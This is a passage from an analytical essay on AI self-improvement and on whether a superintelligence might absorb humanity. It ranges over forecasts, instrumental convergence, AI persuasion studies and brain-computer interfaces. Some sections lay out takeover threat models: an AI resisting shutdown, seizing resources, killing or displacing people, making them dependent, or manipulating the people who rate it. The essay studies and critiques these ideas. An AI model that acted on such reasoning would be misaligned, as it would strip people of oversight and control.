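Six weeks before METR published its findings, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam made a sceptical case about recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later essay on the same blog, summarises his arguments. He argued that OpenAI's data showed AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, he expected each gain in ability to speed up research by less, and accelerating progress to take exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

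METR's findings weaken the last argument, but only for one company and partly because of models the public had not seen. The argument about short pieces of research has held up better, since Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly speeds up their work by assisting them and does not yet do the work alone.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but argue that each unit of it has required more resources. They also estimate that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. In the growth model from the previous section, this makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

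The objection about money is harder to answer. Ball mentions several sceptics of METR's findings, including Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI. One objection he reports is that spending on computing power seems to be driving Anthropic's gains, and is growing even faster than they are. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but computing power also goes into experiments and running the AI assistants. If the acceleration depends on buying ever more computing power, progress could slow when investors stop paying, even if the AI is excellent at research.

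METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. METR's result for well-specified tasks fits this view, but its test scores could not have provided much evidence about messier work.

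### Would the acceleration feed itself?

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson writes that METR's findings made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

He breaks the feedback into three steps: more capable AI does more research work, the extra work increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. The recent evidence mostly concerns the amount of work AI can do, which grew faster than he expected. He learned less about whether extra work can make up for a shortage of computing power. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that this shortage would prevent any large speed-up, but it could still slow progress later. As for the last step, some recent progress may have come simply because AI became easier to improve.

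The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the feedback to be strong. He compares AI research to mathematics, where within a few years AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers to reportedly solving famous problems. He argues that both fields reward enormous persistence in trying ideas that people never got round to. The comparison is reasonable for some AI research, but testing an idea for training a large model may require an expensive experiment in a data centre, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without one.

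One doubling of speed is compatible with either future. Without any further speed-up, progress would follow a new straight line, twice as steep as the old one. If the feedback sustains itself, the line should keep bending upwards. Some readings over the next year or two would help to tell the difference:

- Progress reaches three and then four times its old rate, while training compute grows no faster than before.
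- Each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive, the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Productivity would then double about every five points, instead of about every eight, as their figure for recent models implies.
- The best public scores rise clearly faster than 15 points a year over several releases from different companies.
- Work without clear answers, such as choosing which research questions to pursue, speeds up as well.

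A company could also test directly whether better models speed up AI research. It could randomly assign its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others, give every team the same computing power, and measure how much each team improved a model over several months. This would be much better evidence than asking people how productive they feel.

### Claims that it has already begun

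Elon Musk declared 2026 the year of the singularity. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, points to six days in November that included a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis and rival claimed proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation. If the proofs hold up, they are extraordinary achievements, but they would show how capable AI has become, not whether its own research is speeding up its progress.

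Statements from the companies are more directly relevant and more modest. According to the newsletter article *2027*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", with researchers and models building the next models together. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected this to speed up the company's work further over the next 12 months. The article also reports that OpenAI rated its latest Astra model "High" for self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, "High" meant help comparable to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Fully automated AI research belonged to the next level, "Critical".

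Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If he means that AI is speeding up AI research, METR's findings support him, but only for Anthropic. They don't support Musk's claim if "singularity" means a point after which earlier expectations fail, because METR extended an existing graph and several forecasters simply extended it further.

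In a paper that September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others treated the explosion as a future danger. Olson (2026) reported their warning under a conditional headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

### When forecasters expect it

Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation.

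In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds that AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident of that date than he is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take control from people within six to 12 months. In May, before METR's investigation, Jack Clark estimated a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

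Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave a much later date for artificial general intelligence, with a median of 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the survey's definition required AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could automate its AI research long before AI met that standard in law or teaching. The survey also came before METR's findings. Even so, definitions alone can't explain a gap of more than twenty years, and most of the people who wrote about METR's findings within days already took an explosion seriously.

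### Calls to slow down

Amodei's September essay urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Christiano wants a pause until both security and the methods for making AI do what people intend are much better.

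METR was inside Anthropic when Amodei published the essay, and found that the company was speeding up. Some critics called that a contradiction. In his defence, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so how they build it matters greatly, and that a leading company can push the others towards better practices. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set that example from second place, and that Anthropic's presence in the race makes everyone else hurry.

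Ball worries that fear of AI self-improvement will produce laws against ordinary uses of AI in research. But he would support a law to stop companies from handing control of AI development to AI, and he wants people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact". In absorption through dependence, people would stay in control only in name. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work, but if they really are 12 times as productive with AI, they must be approving a lot of work they don't have time to examine.

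A successful slowdown would make it harder to find out whether the feedback can sustain itself. If companies held back their most capable models, the graphs would flatten for that reason alone, and critics of the slowdown could cite this as proof that there had been nothing to fear.

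## Would a superintelligence have any reason to absorb people?

If AI does improve itself until it far exceeds people, absorbing them is only one of the things it could do. Experts who write about the future of AI mostly expect other outcomes, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts into three groups. Some experts expect whoever builds advanced AI first to dominate everyone else. Others expect AI to escape human control and either kill people or permanently disempower them. The rest think AI will take over much of people's work but leave civilisation recognisable. People do not become part of the AI in any of these futures, so anyone who fears absorption has to explain why an AI would prefer it to the alternatives.

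### Resources and interference

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps with something else, as most people pursue money. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same few instrumental ones, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that breeds better wheat both need computers and electricity, and neither can make progress after someone switches it off. Both therefore have a reason to gather resources and prevent interference, even though nobody gave them those aims.

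*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the case for staying switched on as a comparison:

V(continue) > V(stop)

V is how well each course serves the AI's own goal, after accounting for its drawbacks. The inequality can fail when the task is complete, when another system is taking over, or when the goal includes obeying people who want to stop the AI. Even when it holds, the AI may have no way to resist, or no tendency to try.

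Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in simple models, most possible goals favour keeping options open. Shutdown leaves an agent in a single state for ever, so few goals favour it. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that Turner and colleagues barely argue for the further conjecture that an agent avoiding shutdown would take resources from everyone else. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also finds that the argument needs strong extra premises to predict a catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contends that people's power to override an AI hinders it whatever its goal, but concedes that this establishes an incentive without predicting what the AI will do.

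So a powerful AI would plausibly have some reason to stop people from getting in its way. The table compares the ways it could do that.

| What the AI does | What it gains | What it costs the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serves people | Their permission, labour and help | They can still change its goal or switch it off |
| Ignores them | No fight | They keep some resources and may interfere later |
| Rules them | Obedience and labour | Constant policing |
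| Displaces them | Their land and materials | Resistance, and the loss of some of their labour |
| Kills them | Their land and materials, and no more interference | A possible war, and the loss of all their labour |
| Makes them dependent | Labour and cooperation, with little resistance | Time, and the effort of being useful |
| Joins their minds to its own | No more interference, plus whatever their minds can do | New technology, billions of operations, and upkeep of the brains or copies |

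Absorbing people's minds seems to be the option that would take the most resources. If the AI only wanted people to stop interfering, it could lock them out of its control systems with far fewer. It would have a reason to absorb people only if it wanted something from their minds or bodies.

### Energy, computation, knowledge and experience

In *The Matrix*, machines want people for energy, which is the easiest use to test. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, an average of about 97 watts. Because energy is conserved, the body cannot give back more than this over time, and nearly all of it comes out as low-temperature heat. An ideal engine running between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C could turn only about 5% of that heat into electricity, or roughly 5 watts per person.

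Growing the food wastes even more. Crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while solar panels convert about 20% to electricity. Two or three square metres of panels in a sunny place would supply an average of 97 watts over day and night, without crops or people. The machines in the film also have a form of fusion, so they would not need human batteries.

A better reason would be to use human brains for computation. A 2020 report by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what a human brain does. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about that many on 700 watts. On those figures, a person is about seven times as efficient as the chip, even counting the energy used by the rest of the body. But nobody can load a new program into a brain, and brains sleep, age and have neurons that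 rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. An AI that wanted the brain's efficiency could copy its design without using people. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect designed minds to use fewer resources than people and to be far more varied, so an AI wouldn't need people for fresh perspectives either. They offer no measurements, but nothing in physics makes neurons the best possible components.

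People also know things that nobody has written down, such as how a particular village settles its quarrels. An AI could learn much of this by watching and asking. If it scanned brains to learn the rest, one scan of each would be enough, and it would have no reason to keep the person connected afterwards. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, suggests that an AI obsessed with knowledge might treat life on Earth as a library that took four billion years to write. Such an AI would have a reason to protect that life, and merging everyone into one mind would destroy some of what makes it worth studying.

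If machines cannot be conscious, conscious experience is the one thing an AI might be unable to get except from people. But an AI would seek experience only if experience were part of its goal, because it wouldn't help with other goals. An AI whose goal is to produce wheat, for example, would gain nothing from knowing how bread tastes.

### An AI with no interest in people

Yudkowsky and Soares generalise this reasoning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the book's website, says that happy, healthy, free people "are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

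Their example is an AI that values symmetry. It could rearrange people's atoms into objects with much more symmetry, so it might not keep people even though they are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels. Even if its idea of symmetry required human beings, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using as few resources as possible. In the same way, farmers who wanted eggs bred hens that lay faster and kept them in miserable conditions, and companies are now trying to make beef without cows.

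An AI that needed people the way farmers need livestock would have no reason to leave them free, and might breed them, alter them or wire them together in whatever way produced the most. That need would make this kind of absorption more likely, at least until the AI found a substitute, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to do. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, they note that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and that most of those left are kept because people like them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say the most likely outcome is that AI uses up the Earth for its own ends and wipes people out in the process.

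One reply is that an AI would gain more from trading with people than from absorbing them. This argument relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both benefit from trade even if one is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10.

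The example leaves out the person's upkeep. The AI could make about 420,000 cat videos with the 8.4 million joules that feed someone for a day, while the person could make at most 840. Trade is better for the AI only if it can't or won't take the food supply. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky making a similar point about Europeans who reached the Americas and valued the land more than trade with the people living on it. If trade did protect people, it would also protect them from absorption, because trading partners keep their own minds and property.

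The effort and risk of fighting people are a better reason to expect restraint. Kornetzke asks why a superintelligence would fight eight billion "territorial primates" when the rest of the solar system is empty. Levin, writing on LessWrong, agrees that people would fight back, but concludes that an AI takeover would kill either relatively few people or everyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a merger to avoid such a conflict, though an AI strong enough to ignore people would not need to merge with them for its own safety.

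A superintelligence might also give up very little by leaving people alone. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the sun's light. In the discussion *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. Yet the same commenter puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%. Even a tiny gain would give an AI that places no value on people a reason to kill them, so this argument works only for an AI that cares about people slightly or fears reprisals.

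All of these replies make killing seem less likely without making absorption seem more likely. If people are too hard to fight or too little trouble to be worth removing, an AI can leave them as they are.

### How long would people be useful?

Gregory Stock, who argued in 1993 that humanity and its technology already form one larger being, is much less worried. In an extract from his 2026 book, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, he says AI and people have little to fight over, because AI does best in a cold vacuum while people live in a thin wet film on one planet. He thinks an AI would want more power stations, chips and rare earth minerals. Stock imagines a not very bright AI tricking people into supplying these by convincing them that it was their own idea, then observes that people are already supplying them. Engineers neglect their families to build data centres, and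 countries spend trillions of dollars competing to help.

Stock's joke contains a real reason for an AI to keep people, and it also describes something close to absorption through dependence. But the engineers have their own reasons for the work, including pay and curiosity, and no AI had to trick them. Their work doesn't make them servants of the AI, just as growing wheat doesn't make a farmer a servant of the wheat.

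The usefulness he describes would last only until robots could do the work. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (January 2026) judged it plausible that within five to ten years AI systems could survive and multiply indefinitely without people. The interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'* describes how AI that outperforms the best experts at any computer task could first use human workers to build robots, which within another one or two years could run the mines, repairs and chip factories. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) argues that such AI could fully automate physical production without any new technology, because the machinery is relatively easy to build. If these forecasts are right, people's labour would protect them for only a matter of years.

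Stock also mentions people as insurance against an unexpected crisis. For example, a solar storm might burn out electronics but leave people able to repair them. People could still be useful in this way after their ordinary labour was no longer needed. But this is a reason not to absorb them, because people who could do nothing without the AI would be unable to help in such a crisis.

If an AI did tire of people, Stock writes, it could let them build it into transport, commerce, food and medicine for a hundred years and then switch itself off without warning. He does not expect this, but in his scenario dependence is a stage on the way to extermination. An AI might therefore absorb people, in the sense of making them depend on it, without wanting to keep them.

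### An AI that tries to help

An AI could also absorb people while trying to help them. Suppose a government asks a superintelligence to end loneliness, and the AI interprets this as minimising the hours people spend feeling lonely. Killing everyone would reduce those hours to zero. If its designers have ruled that out, it could sedate or drug people. If people have to stay awake and undrugged, it could give each of them a convincing artificial friend.

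Joining minds becomes the surest method only once the designers have excluded all of these other methods, for instance by requiring that people be conscious and truly known by other people. A careful designer might add that requirement to prevent fakes but forget to require that people remain separate.

A superintelligence trying to end conflict might also have a reason to absorb people, since people merged into one mind with a single set of aims would not fight each other. But it could reduce violence by taking away weapons, and could produce agreement by giving everyone the same advice, without joining their experiences. Ending suffering is a poor reason for joining minds, because one person's pain might then reach everybody, and painkillers would be simpler.

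In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give other examples of goals that are almost right. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same best day forever. One that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people to suit its other preferences, or digitise their brains to save matter. Yudkowsky and Soares think it more likely that an AI would not care about people at all. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt counts changing people into someone totally different without their informed consent as effectively killing them. He thinks AI might acquire preferences about people because they featured so heavily in its training, but doubts that this would be a large factor.

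A superintelligence would surely understand that the government did not mean "merge everyone", but it might not have the goal of doing what the government meant. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers could in principle build an AI whose goal is to do what people mean, but doubt that current training methods can produce one. Such an AI would be much less likely to absorb people in this way, because it could ask before merging anyone.

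### Could an AI talk people into it?

Persuasion would make absorption much easier, since people who agree don't have to be overpowered. The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

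The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI moved them another 4.6 points. Practising against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and its lead disappeared. Participants could hardly tell whether the claims were accurate.

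In the remaining experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

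Changing a view on policy or giving away 21 pence is a much smaller step than agreeing to give up a separate mind. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, so the results are evidence that it can, not that it has any motive to. But the experiments could understate how much an AI might influence someone who trusts it and talks to it every day, because nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

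The fading of an AI's persuasive effect is reassuring only for decisions that people can reverse. Someone who agreed to an irreversible merger on the afternoon of the conversation would have no chance to change their mind later. A compulsory wait of several months would let much of the effect of one conversation wear off, if the AI did not keep talking to the person in the meantime.

### Goals that favour absorption

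An AI that values theorems, wheat or computing power would have more reason to replace people than to absorb them, because machines could eventually do whatever it needs. Absorption becomes more likely when the AI's goal is about people themselves, because machines can't substitute for them. Ending loneliness or winning approval could be such a goal. Companies train today's AI partly on people's ratings, and an AI that came to value good ratings from people might find that the most reliable way to get them was to change the people giving them.

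The goal would also have to give little weight to people's separateness, or to what they would choose without the AI's influence. To produce a hive mind in the strict sense, the goal would also have to favour contact between minds, since an AI can take over people's decisions without connecting them to one another. A designer could produce this strange combination by accident.

An AI needs no special goal to absorb people by making them dependent on it. While it still needs people to build its power stations and leave it switched on, almost any goal gives it some reason to make itself indispensable. Once it can manage without them, an AI that doesn't care about people has little reason to keep them dependent or even to preserve them.

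## Can minds be joined to machines or to each other?

Joining two minds would require getting signals out of one brain and into another. Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both, already do part of this. They let some paralysed people type, talk through a computer and move robotic arms. But they carry far less information than the connection between the two halves of a single brain.

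### How an implant reads and writes

Each time a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode has to sit within about a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron to pick out its firing. For most implants that restore movement or speech, a surgeon places electrodes in or on the motor cortex, which controls the muscles. The patient tries to make movements on cue, such as bending one finger, while software learns which patterns of firing go with which attempts. The software can then estimate the intended movement from the pattern and turn it into a cursor movement or a letter.

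The N1 implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026). A surgeon removes a disc of skull and a robot sews the threads into the brain, as Vance describes in *The Merge*, a profile of the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh. According to the company's account in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), people at first move a cursor by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

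To write to the brain, a device sends pulses of current that make nearby neurons fire. This is crude, because the current excites neighbouring neurons together and they can do different jobs, but it can still be very useful. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012), a paper about connecting brains, points out that cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve with only 16 to 22 electrodes, yet many users can follow speech without visual cues. Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, Blindsight, would turn camera images into pulses in the visual cortex. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026), Musk compares the early picture quality to Atari graphics, and the company had not reported implanting the device in anyone by November 2026.

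### The companies in late 2026

Only about a hundred people have received an implanted interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). More than 30 of them have Neuralink's. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let it start a pivotal trial, the kind that gathers evidence for permission to sell a device. The participants will have ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the neurons that control muscles. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant.

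| Company | Where the device goes | Electrodes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Inside the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 people; pivotal trial approved in 2026 |
| Paradromics | Inside the cortex | 421 | FDA approved a speech trial in 2025 |
| Precision Neuroscience | On the surface of the brain | 1,024 | FDA cleared it in 2025 for up to 30 days' use |
| Synchron | In a blood vessel beside the motor cortex | 16 | Six patients in its first US trial |
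| Merge Labs | Not announced; uses ultrasound | None | No applications announced |

Neuralink has grown far more slowly than Musk predicted. In July 2024 he expected a thousand patients by 2026 (Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*). The electrodes have also been unreliable. After some threads pulled out of the brain of Arbaugh, the first patient, only 10% to 15% of his electrodes worked, and in the second patient 39% did (Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*). Neuralink says it has since obtained better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also reports no serious adverse events caused by the device (Santhosh, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*).

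Merge Labs is named after the merger its backers hope for. Investors including Sam Altman and OpenAI gave it $252 million. Its team includes researchers who previously used ultrasound to detect brain signals related to hearing in people with head injuries. Ultrasound bounces off moving red blood cells, and active neurons receive more blood, so changes in blood flow show roughly which areas are working. Using ultrasound could avoid brain surgery, which matters if healthy people are ever to use such a device.

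Another ultrasound company, Aleph, claims that the method could record from a million points across the brain, each under a millimetre across, whereas 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain (*Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026)). But each point would contain thousands of neurons, and blood flow takes seconds to respond to firing that lasts milliseconds. Aleph's milestone in June was a detailed image of blood vessels taken through the skull, which is far from reading thoughts. The Chinese company Gestala wants to use focused ultrasound to write to the brain as well. It has raised about $84 million, but its first product is still in development, according to Gestala's *China's BCI Race Accelerates* (2026).

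### Restoring a function or sharing a thought?

Brain implants have worked best for people who know what they want to do but can't move the muscles to do it. At the University of California, Davis, an implant has let Casey Harrell, who has ALS, speak with 99% accuracy over two years of independent use, and he works full time (Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). The BrainGate research group used a similar approach to let two paralysed people type by trying to move their fingers as if on a keyboard. The faster one reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Calibrating the system took as few as 30 sentences. Neuralink reports 40 words a minute for some participants and is aiming for 140, the speed of conversation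 (Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026)).

Engineers also measure speed in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. In 2017, three volunteers at Stanford controlled a computer at 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second. One of Neuralink's participants has passed 10, slightly more than most people manage with a mouse. Paradromics advertises more than 200 in *Clinical Study*, but it measured this by playing sounds to sheep and decoding which ones they had heard. That test shows how much the hardware can pick up, but it is weak evidence of how fast a person could communicate with it.

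All the human results above depend on attempts to move. By the time someone tries to say a sentence, they have already chosen the words, so the implant only has to carry the message past the damaged nerves. The memories and feelings behind the sentence involve many other parts of the brain. The AI in Arbaugh's system interprets signals for moving a cursor and takes no part in his thinking, although Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

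In 2025 Erin Kunz, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% of words correct from a vocabulary of 125,000. The brain signals resembled those for attempted speech but were weaker. To protect privacy, the researchers also tested an imagined password that kept the decoder off until the user wanted it. The study decoded only thoughts in the form of words, and plenty of thinking doesn't take that form.

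Some of the accuracy comes from language models, which correct unlikely sequences of letters or sounds. As these models improve, they could complete whole sentences from a few weak signals. The user would speak faster but contribute less of each sentence, and might accept a fluent suggestion because correcting it takes effort. The user's words would then become more like the AI's, even if the connection to the brain had not improved.

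### Brain-to-brain experiments

Several laboratories have connected brains directly. In 2013 Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of a rat as it pressed one of two levers, then sent matching pulses to the motor cortex of another rat. The second rat had to choose the same lever without seeing the first rat's cue. It was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which amounts to about 0.06 bits per choice. A year later, another group sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from a person in India to people in France, using scalp electrodes to record from the sender and magnetic stimulation to reach the receivers' brains. The link carried about two bits a minute, so each five-bit letter took about two and a half minutes.

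The best-known experiment with more than two people is BrainNet, which Linxing Jiang, Andrea Stocco, Rajesh Rao and colleagues published in 2019. Five groups of three people played a simplified version of the game Tetris. In each group, two senders could see a falling block and the gap at the bottom of the screen. The receiver could see the block but not the gap, and had to decide whether to turn the block round. A trial worked like this:

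1. Each sender looked at one of two flashing lights, at 17 flashes a second for "turn it" or 15 for "leave it".
2. The sender's visual cortex responded at the same rate as the light, so electrodes on the scalp could detect the choice.
3. A computer passed each answer to a magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head. For "turn it", the coil gave a pulse strong enough to make the receiver see a flash of light. For "leave it", it gave a weaker pulse that produced no flash.
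4. The receiver combined the two answers and used the same flashing lights to choose.
5. The senders saw the result and sent a second round of advice, and the receiver could change the decision.

The two senders each sent one bit in each of two rounds, so they could transmit at most four bits per trial. The groups got 81.25% of trials right. If half the blocks needed turning and mistakes were equally common in both directions, the receiver's answer provided about 0.3 bits of information on the correct move. When the researchers deliberately corrupted one sender's messages, receivers learned to rely on the other sender.

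BrainNet was a real achievement in reading from two people's brains and writing to a third person's, but the receiver did not experience the senders' thoughts. The receiver saw flashes and knew what they meant because the researchers had explained the code beforehand. The same code would have worked with flashes from a torch. The three people briefly pursued a shared plan, so they had some rational unity, but they had no more experiential unity than people texting each other.

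### The gap in numbers

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, whether someone is typing, talking or playing a video game. Over a 16-hour day this comes to:

10 bits × 57,600 seconds = 576,000 bits = 72 kilobytes

Zheng and Meister predicted that a brain implant would let Elon Musk communicate with a computer no faster than he could by telephone. Neuralink's best published speeds for cursor control are consistent with that prediction so far.

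Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the estimate leaves out the constant unconscious adjustments people make when they move. The estimate also measures what people deliberately express, whereas joined minds would exchange signals that never become words or actions. Zheng and Meister themselves say the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

The corpus callosum, the bundle of at least 200 million fibres between the two halves of the brain, is a better comparison for joining minds. The number of electrodes in a 1,000-electrode implant would have to double about 18 times to reach 200 million. Sotala and Valpola think that joining two minds would take a similar number of connections, "probably at least millions". Reaching one million would take 10 doublings.

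How long that takes depends on how fast the number of neurons researchers can record at once grows. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that this number had doubled every 7.4 years since the 1950s. In 2022 Anne Urai and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about five years for electrodes and less than two for optical methods. The number of electrodes in human implants has grown at a similar pace to other electrode recording, doubling every 5.3 years, from 96 in a 2006 device cited by Sotala and Valpola to 1,024 in Arbaugh's in 2024.

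| Trend | Doubling time | To a million connections | To 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons, 1950s to 2011 | 7.4 years | 74 years | 133 years |
| Electrodes in human implants, 2006 to 2024 | 5.3 years | 53 years | 95 years |
| Electrode recordings, 2022 estimate | About 5 years | 50 years | 90 years |
| Optical recordings, 2022 estimate | Less than 2 years | Less than 20 years | Less than 36 years |

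The optical trend is the most encouraging but the least relevant to people, because it comes mostly from animals whose neurons scientists have genetically altered to glow when active, often after opening the skull. These trends also concern reading from neurons, and nobody can yet stimulate a million chosen neurons in a person. A superintelligence might greatly speed up the engineering, but brains would still need time to learn to use the new signals.

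Fibre count is only a rough guide to what joining minds would require. One electrode may pick up several neurons or none. Many fibres in the corpus callosum may carry similar information, in which case far fewer would be enough. Michael Miller, Lukas Volz and colleagues reported in 2025 that the two halves of a patient's brain still worked together almost normally after surgeons had left only about a centimetre of the corpus callosum intact. But those halves had developed together since before birth. Two strangers' brains would not have, so they might need much more than the same number of wires.

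Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head in 2006, have a bridge of tissue between their brains. Their family and doctors say one twin can see what the other's eyes see, yet the girls have different tastes and personalities. The evidence comes mostly from observation rather than controlled experiments, but it suggests that brains can share some experience without becoming one person, at least if they are connected as they develop. No one knows whether adult brains could learn to do the same.

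### An extra piece of cortex

Sotala and Valpola first consider wiring two brains together directly. They argue that cutting the corpus callosum to treat epilepsy produces two conscious minds, so connecting two brains should produce one mind with access to both sets of knowledge. But the surgery may not reliably divide a mind, and if it doesn't, connecting two brains may not reliably unite their minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues found two split-brain patients who could respond with either hand to things anywhere in their field of vision, though they could not compare things on the left with things on the right.

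Sotala and Valpola prefer an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex. They expect the brain and the exocortex to learn each other's signals over months or years, until the person could no longer tell which of them was doing the thinking. Two people could then connect their exocortices through a standard interface and communicate at once, as strangers can when they already share a language. An economist connected to a physicist might notice a link between their fields that neither could have found alone. Sotala and Valpola think a biological brain supports only one conscious focus of attention, but an exocortex might let several run at once while drawing on a shared memory.

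The proposal rests on three assumptions about the cortex:

- It uses variations of one basic method to process every kind of information.
- Scientists understand fairly well how it produces attention and the unity of consciousness.
- It can move information from one area to another, so an exocortex could gradually take over its work.

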